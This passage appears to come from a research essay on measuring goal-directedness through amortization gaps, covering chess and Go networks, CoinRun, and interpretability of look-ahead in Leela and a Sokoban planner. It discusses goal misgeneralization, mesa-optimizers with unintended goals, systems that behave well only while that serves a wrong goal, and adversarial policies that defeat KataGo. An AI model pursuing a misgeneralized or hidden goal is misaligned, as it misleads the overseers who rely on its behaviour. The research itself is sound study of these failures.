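Most of the matches between networks and search programs used positions like those the networks had trained on. A policy that has learned good habits and a policy that works out each move can do equally well on such positions. Changing the conditions distinguishes them better, because an explicit optimizer can take the change into account at once, while an amortized policy depends on how well its training generalizes to the new cases.

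Psychologists use this kind of test to distinguish habits from goal-directed action. Suppose a rat that has learned to press a lever for food is allowed to eat its fill and then given the lever again. If it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, the pressing is a habit. *Motivational control of habits* describes this insensitivity to a reward's current value as a hallmark of habitual action. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, a goal-directed system adapts quickly after such a change, while a habitual one first needs new experience of the reward. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* explains that a planner with a model of its environment can work out how a change in one place affects other places without visiting them.

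In chess, a tester can set up strange positions and keep the usual goal, or can change what counts as winning. Changing the goal is closer to the experiment with the rat. It is also a much harder test for a network whose only input is the board, because the tester has no way to include the new goal in that input.

### The level of a gap and its growth

Let R be the reference optimizer's score and P the policy's. The gap is R − P, and its growth when conditions change is

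(R_new − P_new) − (R_old − P_old) = (P_old − P_new) − (R_old − R_new)

The gap therefore grows by the policy's drop in performance after the change minus the reference's drop. If the new positions are simply harder for both, the two drops roughly cancel.

Suppose a search scores 0.80 in familiar positions and 0.70 in strange ones. One policy falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so its gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. Another falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so its gap stays at 0.25. The two policies are equally good in strange positions, but the first relied heavily on familiarity, while the second behaves like a weak player who is working things out. The growth of the gap therefore helps with the problem of the weak player, which the level of the gap can't solve.

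Growth has its own weaknesses. A network could plan internally and still fail because it misreads an unfamiliar board, and a policy made up entirely of habits could show no growth because its training happened to cover the new conditions. (MEG also depends on the situations a policy meets, so it would need the same comparison.)

### Chess with unfamiliar pieces

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran tests of this kind on a 270-million-parameter transformer. They trained it to predict Stockfish's preferred move in positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The network could choose illegal moves, so the tests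 also checked whether its moves were legal.

The strange positions included these boards and the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In the most extreme set, White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
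| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned rules that carry over to new boards. In the puzzles with unfamiliar pieces, it made only four illegal moves, all with pieces that were shielding its own king from attack, and one of the four would have been checkmate if it had been legal.

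The agreement column is harder to interpret, because it measures action disagreement rather than lost value. Puzzles usually have only one good move, and there the change of pieces lowered the network's score by less than three percentage points. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, so the drop in agreement from 56 to 31 percent may reflect a large loss of value or a very small one. With the rooks and knights, White has 60 or 70 legal moves by a rough count, so random legal moves would agree with Stockfish about as often as the network did. But White's advantage is so large that most of these moves probably preserve the win.

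Chess960 starting positions give better evidence of habit. In 695 of 959 positions, the network moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares forward, as players often do in ordinary chess. Stockfish did so in only 267 and spread its choices over many more pawns as the pieces behind them changed.

Complete games show more directly how much the change reduces playing strength. Mészáros and colleagues held a tournament in each of three games between the network and five versions of Stockfish, and every pair of players met 100 times. The five versions were the engine's skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20, which weaken it by adding noise to its search. For the third game, Horde, they used a related program, Fairy-Stockfish.

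| Game | Level-4 engine | Network | Network's deficit | Implied score against level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 205 | 88 | 117 | 34% |
| Chess960 | 240 | −110 | 350 | 12% |
| Horde | 384 | −350 | 734 | 1% |

The three tournaments have no common rating scale, and even the deficits are only roughly comparable, because the same amount of noise may weaken an engine more in one game than in another. As a partial check, the level-0 and level-4 engines were 458 points apart in standard chess, 467 in Chess960 and 607 in Horde. The scales for standard chess and Chess960 therefore match well, and the 233 points by which the gap grew between them are large compared with the margins of up to 30 points on the individual ratings. The Horde scale seems to be stretched by about a third. Shrinking it to match standard chess would reduce the Horde deficit from 734 to about 550, which is still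 the largest of the three.

In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network took over when the opening was mostly finished. Its stock opening moves therefore can't explain its deficit, and what it had learned about the later game must also have carried over poorly.

On Lichess, though, the network seemed to lose almost no strength, with a rating of 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in fast games of standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 weakens people as well, because they also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. If so, the human opponents lost about as much strength as the network, and the gap measured against them did not appear to grow. A test for such habits should therefore use a reference that doesn't share them.

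But the Lichess ratings are weak evidence for this or any other claim. The network's opponents were people in 57 percent of its Chess960 games but only 14 percent of its standard games, and other programs in the rest. The average opponent was rated 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess. The network scored 30 percent in Chess960, which would imply a rating of about 1900 if every opponent had been rated 2041. Either its opponents varied widely in strength or its rating had not settled after 100 games.

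### Horde, where the goal changes too

In Lichess' *Horde*, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns, including any that have promoted. The position is strange to the network whichever side it plays, but the goal is new only when it plays Black, and its input doesn't indicate the change.

The network still made legal moves 94.7 percent of the time as White and 97.2 percent as Black. It seems to have won 76 games in total, 45 as Black and 31 as White. The paper's text reports 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table and overall score of 15 percent imply that 76 is the total for both colours.

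Mészáros and colleagues find it notable that the network did better with a new goal than with an army of pawns and the usual goal. The difference may only reflect that Black has the easier game. Black won 61 percent of the games that the engines played against each other.

A network can also win as Black without adapting. Capturing the opponent's pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and a network that has learned to do this will sometimes capture all of them. Antichess would be a harder test, because a player wins by losing every piece. It starts from the same position as ordinary chess, so the network would play its ordinary moves, which work against the new goal.

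So would Stockfish, if someone made it choose moves for such a game without changing its code. It can't play Horde, and *Chess Variant Engines*, a catalogue of programs, lists Chess960 as the only variant Stockfish supports. Fairy-Stockfish applies Stockfish's search to many related games, with little tuning for each. Users can define a new game in a configuration file, and the search then works towards the new goal without retraining.

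An explicit optimizer can therefore be as tied to its built-in goal as a network is. Stockfish copes with a shuffled back row because it searches. Whether a search program can take up a new goal depends on whether its programmers made the goal something a user can change. By the standard of the rat experiment, Stockfish would be a creature of habit, even though it compares options against an objective at every move. **A system's failure to adopt a new goal is not evidence that it lacks a goal.**

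### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Changing only the situations can also mislead a tester. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly instead, the agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

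This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but appears to pursue something other than the intended objective, which here was the coin. Throughout training, running to the right had worked just as well as going for the coin.

The agent still picks up many coins by accident. In a version of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. With the coin as the objective and a reference that nearly always reaches it, the gap would be about 40 percentage points, up from close to zero in training. By the proposal's reasoning, such a large increase suggests a bundle of habits with no goal, but the agent is visibly heading for the right-hand end of the level. With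 reaching that end as the objective, the gap would be small in both training and the test.

This is the main counterexample to reading a large gap as a lack of goal-directedness. Langosco and colleagues also tested this formally in a small maze, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. The test gave a policy that went to the goal's old location a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. It gave 7 percent to a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Every policy except the one that found the goal would have a large gap when measured against reaching the goal's new location.

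Sometimes the mistaken goal is a means to the intended one. In another game that Langosco and colleagues tested, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless.

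The CoinRun agent had two parts whose goals seem to have differed. One chose the actions, and the other, the critic, estimated the value of each situation during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it reached the wall, leaving the positions that the critic rated best. So if a tester built a reference optimizer by searching with the agent's critic, the reference would stop at the wall and the policy would show a gap against it. The reference also wouldn't reveal the intended objective, because neither part had learned to value the coin.

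Training can easily leave such a mistake in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can come close to the highest possible average reward if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the coin were somewhere else in one level out of every 1,000, an agent that always missed it in those levels would lose only a thousandth of the available reward. Its average gap would be tiny, even though its gap in those levels would be all the available reward.

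The paper's remedy is to train on the situations with the largest regret, the difference between a policy's score and the best possible score. This is the same as the gap against a perfect reference. In theory, keeping the largest regret small prevents this kind of misgeneralization. Current training methods do this imperfectly, and some agents in the paper's experiments still learned the wrong goal. This is a reason for testers to report the largest gap they can find as well as the average.

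A little variety in the coin's position during training can also make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

### Searching for the objective that fits

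The natural response to CoinRun is to measure the gap against many objectives and look for one whose gap stays small when conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for MEG, because a true goal may keep predicting a system's behaviour under new conditions, while a spurious goal predicts it only where the two goals coincide. They leave this to future work.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows that such a search can work in a simple setting. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most then trained on another object. After training, they gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents.

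The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the remaining quarter. In 89.7 percent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So 24 numbers summarized most of what an agent would do in 276 unfamiliar environments, which is strong behavioural evidence of stable goals.

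The preferences also depended on the agent's history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even if they no longer brought a reward. An agent tested only against its most recent goal could therefore show a gap that comes from an earlier one.

Such a search takes a lot of computation. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects, or 27,600 for every agent, in mazes with only 24 candidate goals. Measuring gaps would also require a reference optimizer for each candidate. More importantly, someone has to think of the candidates. A list of objects would not have included "run to the right", the goal that best describes the agent in CoinRun.

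Intuition is unreliable for deciding what belongs on the list. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young, however, found that shape usually had the larger effect.

Candidate objectives that agree in most situations also take special experiments to separate. In CoinRun, "run to the right" and "run to the wall" predict the same behaviour until someone makes the wall passable. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say in advance how plausible each objective is, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. With enough candidates, one will fit by luck. A tester can guard against this by choosing the objective under one set of changed conditions and measuring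 the gap under another.

### When the search fails too

All of these tests assume that the reference optimizer still performs well after the change. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found positions in which it does not. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which combines a network with tree search in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary only on games against fixed copies of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

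The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The table shows KataGo's results against it with different amounts of search, measured in positions examined per move. KataGo played only 50 games at each of the two largest amounts.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by KataGo |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4,096 positions | 3% |
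| 1 million | 18% |
| 10 million | 28% |

Since the network alone wins none of these games, the right-hand column also gives its gap against each search. With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games, but the measured gap is only 3 percentage points. The true shortfall is close to 100 points, because a good amateur can beat the adversary, and nearly all of that shortfall is search error. A good amateur would be a better reference here than KataGo, which would lead a tester to conclude that its network plays these games almost as well as possible.

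Search helps so little because it relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates the ring as safe in all of them, averaging thousands of those evaluations doesn't correct the mistake. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of a game that it went on to lose, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. Even searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a fast home computer, didn't solve the problem. Training doesn't remove the error either if the search never finds the right answer, because KataGo's network learns its moves by imitating the search.

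After this discovery, KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case the type of network caused the weakness. Each defence worked well or fairly well against older attacks, but new adversaries defeated all three. The latest official network, from May 2024, lost 56 percent of these games while examining 65,536 positions per move. The transformer lost 78 percent with the same amount of search.

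Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that exposes its misjudgement. Expert iteration has the same weakness, since the expert and the apprentice learn from the same games.

More search fixes some of these errors. One adversary won 81 percent of its games against the network from the nine-round defence when the network examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Another beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move and, according to *Beyond the Board*, in 27 percent at 65,536. The reference's weakness therefore depends on both the attack and the search budget, and a tester can't assume that a budget large enough for ordinary games will be enough for strange ones.

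Go programs have the exact rules of the game, but many planners for robots and similar tasks must learn how the world responds to their actions, and what they learn can go out of date. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) tested a planner of this kind under eight changes to how its environments behaved. Continuing to train the model during the test raised the planner's best scores by an average of 153 percent compared with leaving the model unchanged. With the unchanged model, the planner was still an explicit optimizer and still compared its options afresh, but its model no longer matched the environment.

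A change in such a model can even act like a change of goal. In one common design, the planner imagines the result of each possible plan as a point z in an abstract space, and picks the plan whose point is closest to a goal g. Suppose that further training moves every prediction by the same amount s. The distances then become

‖(z + s) − g‖ = ‖z − (g − s)‖

so the planner chooses exactly as it would if the predictions had stayed put and the goal had moved to g − s. *GOALPOST* (2026) found that most of the benefit of retraining on one task worked in this way. Retraining raised the success rate by 25.4 percentage points, and the bulk of the gain came from a shift shared by all the predictions. Before retraining, the planner had in effect been aiming at the wrong place. A policy that aimed at the right place would have shown a gap against it, or even beaten it, without any fault of its own.

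## Evidence from inside the networks

A programmer could search the whole game of noughts and crosses once to fill in a table of perfect moves, then delete the search program. Suppose a network chooses the same moves as the table, but does so by internally working through the possible replies each time. Measured against perfect play, both have an amortization gap of zero.

The network and the table are equally goal-directed towards winning in the behavioural sense, and MEG gives them the same score because it depends only on how a policy acts. Only the network is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense. The table has no representation of winning and supplies each move without comparing anything. Its entries came from a search for winning moves, but that search finished before the first game.

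A larger board might separate the table from the network, because the table has no entries for it and the network's search might still work. So someone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour can reply that the two do behave differently in situations that the first test left out. But a bigger table could cover those situations, or any other finite list of tests.

Size rules out most lookup tables in practice. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, draws an analogy with automata, which are simple abstract machines. Some automata can follow several paths at once. Each has an equivalent that follows only one path, but the equivalent usually needs exponentially more states, up to about a million to replace a machine with 20. A compact machine with the same behaviour is therefore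 probably not limited to one path. Similarly, a chess network is too small to be a lookup table, but it could still be a large collection of rules of thumb.

### Can training put a search inside a network?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself performs optimization. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that training might produce one because a model that must handle varied inputs may do better by searching for good answers than by memorizing them. Such a model's goal could differ from the intended one, as in CoinRun. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds an argument from compression, that training with limited resources favours simple solutions and a short search procedure can generate very complex behaviour. These arguments make internal search plausible but don't show that it happens.

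Millidge addressed this question in a postscript to his essay on direct and amortized optimization. He accepted that for some problems the best way to reproduce an optimizer's answers may be to run an optimizer, but he thought the design of current networks made powerful internal search difficult. Search requires many repeated steps and branching, while a typical network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. He was unsure of this, and expected that larger or differently designed networks might make such search easier.

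One objection is that a fixed number of layers limits how many steps a network can compute in sequence, but not how many alternatives each layer can process at once, so a network could extend many lines of play in parallel. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found something like this in a recent Leela network. The computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel, and each gradually converges on the squares its move involves.

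Another objection is that many networks are recurrent, meaning they feed the results of earlier computation back in. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Agents without recurrence gained from extra layers, while recurrent ones did best with two to four, apparently because they could continue a computation from one move to the next. *Looped Actor* (2026) tested a network that runs the same layers repeatedly. The looped network beat one that used the same amount of computation by a large margin only in tasks where most decisions require planning several steps ahead.

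These results weaken Millidge's argument without refuting it, since he was talking about powerful search. A network with 15 layers may have room for little more than a short look-ahead.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a search in Leela's policy network, which had learned from the tree searches of an earlier version of Leela. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information it stores in a particular square's activations.

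The 22,500 chess puzzles in the test were chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White gives mate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the third move will land.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that ruined the winning idea but barely affected the weaker network's answer. They ran Leela on both versions, then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original, a technique called activation patching. Patching the third move's square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential unrelated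 square would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

They also found a route this information takes. A transformer's attention heads carry information between positions in its input, which here are the squares of the board. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero was enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Zeroing all 4,095 of the head's other connections together had much less effect.

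Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, the correct first move lost at least as much in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do once it reached that square.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a given fact from another network's activations. A probe trained on Leela's activations predicted the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy, against 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

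The patching results are stronger evidence than the probe, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. But patching doesn't fully distinguish look-ahead from a well-learned pattern. A player who has memorized "sacrifice on g6, then mate on h4" would also need to check h4 before sacrificing. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and tested only whether Leela represents the best line, not whether it compares several lines.

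Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same head also carries information back from the fifth move. The head responds when the opponent captures a piece on the square it has just moved to and play then moves elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the sequence or later. This looks more like a general method than memorized combinations. Probes detected the seventh move only weakly, so the network probably doesn't look much further than that.

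To find out whether Leela compares alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, so each first move's score seems to depend on what comes after it. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one move strengthens the other even if Leela makes no comparison before the final step. A proper search in chess must also account for the opponent's best reply. Probes could decode replies from Leela's activations, but when a reply landed on a new square, patching that square had no significant direct effect. Cruz concluded that the evidence can't establish whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

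### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how to read off the move that the same Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after any given layer. In thousands of puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

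Patching and probing gave much the same results on 8,648 forgotten puzzles as on solved ones, so Leela's look-ahead was still working. The later layers had shifted towards safer play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68 percent.

The kind of search that produces Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average in these positions, so the amortization gap is real. Leela's value estimate also favoured the position after the correct move in 97 percent of cases. The network's look-ahead found the move, but something closer to habit overrode it. A tester who saw only the output might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network plays from habit and can't look two moves ahead.

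The override is usually helpful. Stopping one layer early would solve many of these puzzles, but it would lower Leela's rating in ordinary games by about 600 Elo points. Adjusting the activations to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This supports the proposed explanation, but less strongly than it first appears, because in a more general set of puzzles the same adjustment also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward attacking play, so some of the recovered solutions may have come from a general push towards attack and not from removing the override.

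*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a similar failure in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. The paper traces the low probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration. Comparing the results of the two moves would have shown that the queen move was checkmate, so the network does not reliably search even one move ahead.

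### Plans in Sokoban

Networks trained to play Sokoban give clearer evidence of planning. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network for such tasks, with three layers that run three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, with no search program to imitate. In the version that later researchers studied, the network loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

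In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

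The researchers then tried to change these routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the path to take. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

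| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these routes to choose its moves. It may also evaluate them, but this is less certain. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked, but they describe this evidence as qualitative.

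Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels and stricter definitions. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended 49 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time if success with any one of the three other directions counted. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which is the kind of persistence that people associate with goals.

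They found strong evidence that the network forms a plan, but not that it searches. They couldn't find where the network stored the value of a plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare plans by value.

A follow-up revised this conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning process directly in the network's weights:

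1. The network marks short stretches of path beside the boxes and targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths lead away from the same square in different directions, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

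The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. Erasing the long-term contents of those channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

The network chooses between competing paths without calculating the value of each. Training penalized it for every step, but a path's activation strength doesn't reflect its length. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this finding to make the network take the longer of two paths.

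The paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. That seems fair if a mesa-optimizer is a network that builds possible plans and selects among them for a purpose. By the stricter 2024 definition, the case is incomplete, because the network compares its plans using a quantity that only correlates with value.

### Extra thinking time as a gap within one network

Because the Sokoban network is recurrent, researchers can give it more time by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six of these thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. The 2025 paper gives the same figure for ten steps. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it placed the first box about four steps too early without it.

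This is a kind of amortization gap. It measures how much worse the network performs when it answers sooner than when it has more time, with the same weights in both cases. Unlike the gap between AlphaZero with and without search, it involves no outside search program, so any improvement from the extra time comes from computation that the network learned.

This test also reverses the proposal's reasoning, which counts a small gap as evidence of goal-directedness. A lookup table gives the same answer however much time it has, so its gap here would be zero. A positive gap is evidence that the network is still working something out. Slow recognition of the board could also produce a positive gap, but Bush and colleagues found that the routes their probes decoded became more accurate during five thinking steps. They also found that, among versions of the network saved during training, those with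 more readable plans generally gained more from the extra time.

The network also gains time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Its plans also improved faster while it was pacing than at comparable moments in other levels.

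Pacing makes the network look worse when compared with an ideal player, because the network loses points and its moves differ from those of a reference that already has the solution. A tester who knew only the gap would count pacing as a defect, although it is some of the best evidence that the network plans.

Most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and on medium levels it later declined slowly. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network became better at judging when to think. If so, a shrinking gap of this kind doesn't mean that planning has disappeared. The success rate also fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, whereas a complete search program would keep solving more levels with more time.

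### Does the mechanism matter?

Much of the writing on goal-directedness defines it by behaviour alone. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* summarizes a review of this literature in which adamShimi identified five properties of goal-directed systems, all of which an observer could check without examining a system's internals. The system's possible goals come from a restricted set, and ascribing one to it helps to explain and predict what it does. The system also keeps pursuing its goal when the environment changes, takes long-term consequences into account and achieves the goal efficiently.

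The case for defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone is that a system affects the world only through what it does. If a lookup table and a planner would act identically in every situation, an opponent has no reason to care which is playing. A behavioural definition also avoids assuming how planning works inside a network. If researchers had looked only for something like tree search, they would have missed the Sokoban network's race between paths.

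Testers see only a sample of situations, so they can't verify a claim about how a system behaves "in every situation". Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal. Knowing the mechanism behind the behavior could help predict how the system behaves in untested situations.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. It doesn't require long-term planning, arguing that a short-sighted optimizer is less dangerous but no less goal-directed. It also conjectures that, given complicated enough goals and diverse enough environments, systems that are behaviourally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed. If that were true, a small amortization gap across varied situations would be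 good evidence of internal optimization. But the post leaves open how much "cached optimization" rules of thumb can hold, and the strength of chess networks without search suggests that they may hold a great deal.

Dividing a network into goal and process also requires a goal that can be changed separately from the process. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes goals as representations that combine systematically with others, so that changing the goal changes behaviour in a predictable way. The evidence for internal plans is much stronger than the evidence for internal goals of this kind. The Sokoban experiments changed the network's plans but not its goal. The goal of getting boxes onto targets may exist only in the weights that start paths at targets, in which case there is no separate goal to swap.

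Even good mechanistic evidence isn't enough to predict how a system will act. Someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence from behaviour, from what a network represents, and from what it causally uses. It rates the last kind strongest but finds little of it so far.

A plan written out by a system is weaker evidence than any of these experiments. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. On one board it wrote out a sensible plan, including the move its opponent would have to make, and chose a perfect move, but in the same text it got the contents of the board wrong. The paper attributes such moves to features of the prompt rather than to a search from the actual position. The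 model's gap on those boards is zero, as the table's would be.

### Does a gap that survives change reveal a search?

A gap that stays small in unfamiliar situations is good evidence that a policy is not a table, but much weaker evidence that it runs a search, because rules of thumb that generalize well can also keep the gap small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap would stay small after some change in 90 percent of policies with an internal search, 60 percent of policies with such rules of thumb, and 1 percent of tables. Seeing it stay small would then multiply the odds of a search rather than a table by 90, but the odds of a search rather than good rules of thumb by only 1.5.

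The Sokoban network could generalize such rules because it applies the same weights at every square. Whatever it learns in one corner works everywhere, so a rule such as "if there is a target to the right of the box, push right" would carry over to a board of any size without any planning.

A gap can also grow when a network does plan. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final stage of the Sokoban network so that it could play on boards larger than the 10 by 10 grids it was trained on. The adapted network solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Measured against a reference that solves every level, its gap would grow from about 55 to 87 percentage points. Larger levels are harder, and the new final stage was less accurate than the old one. Still, no one would guess from these scores that the network plans its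 routes.

A more informative test changes the length of the plan a task requires and keeps everything else simple. A limited planner should fail when the route is too long, whereas a collection of habits should fail when the board looks strange. On plain zigzag corridors, the adapted network solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none from 16 by 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. The 2025 paper had identified the weights that extend paths, and strengthening these weights by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to hold longer routes together and solve a 40 by 40 level. That repair is better evidence of internal planning than a small gap on the larger boards would have been.

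## Language models that answer at once or deliberate

A language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first use more computation, either by writing several answers and choosing one or by reasoning in text. If a developer trains the model to give the slower method's answer immediately, any loss in quality relative to that method is an amortization gap.

### Choosing the best of n answers

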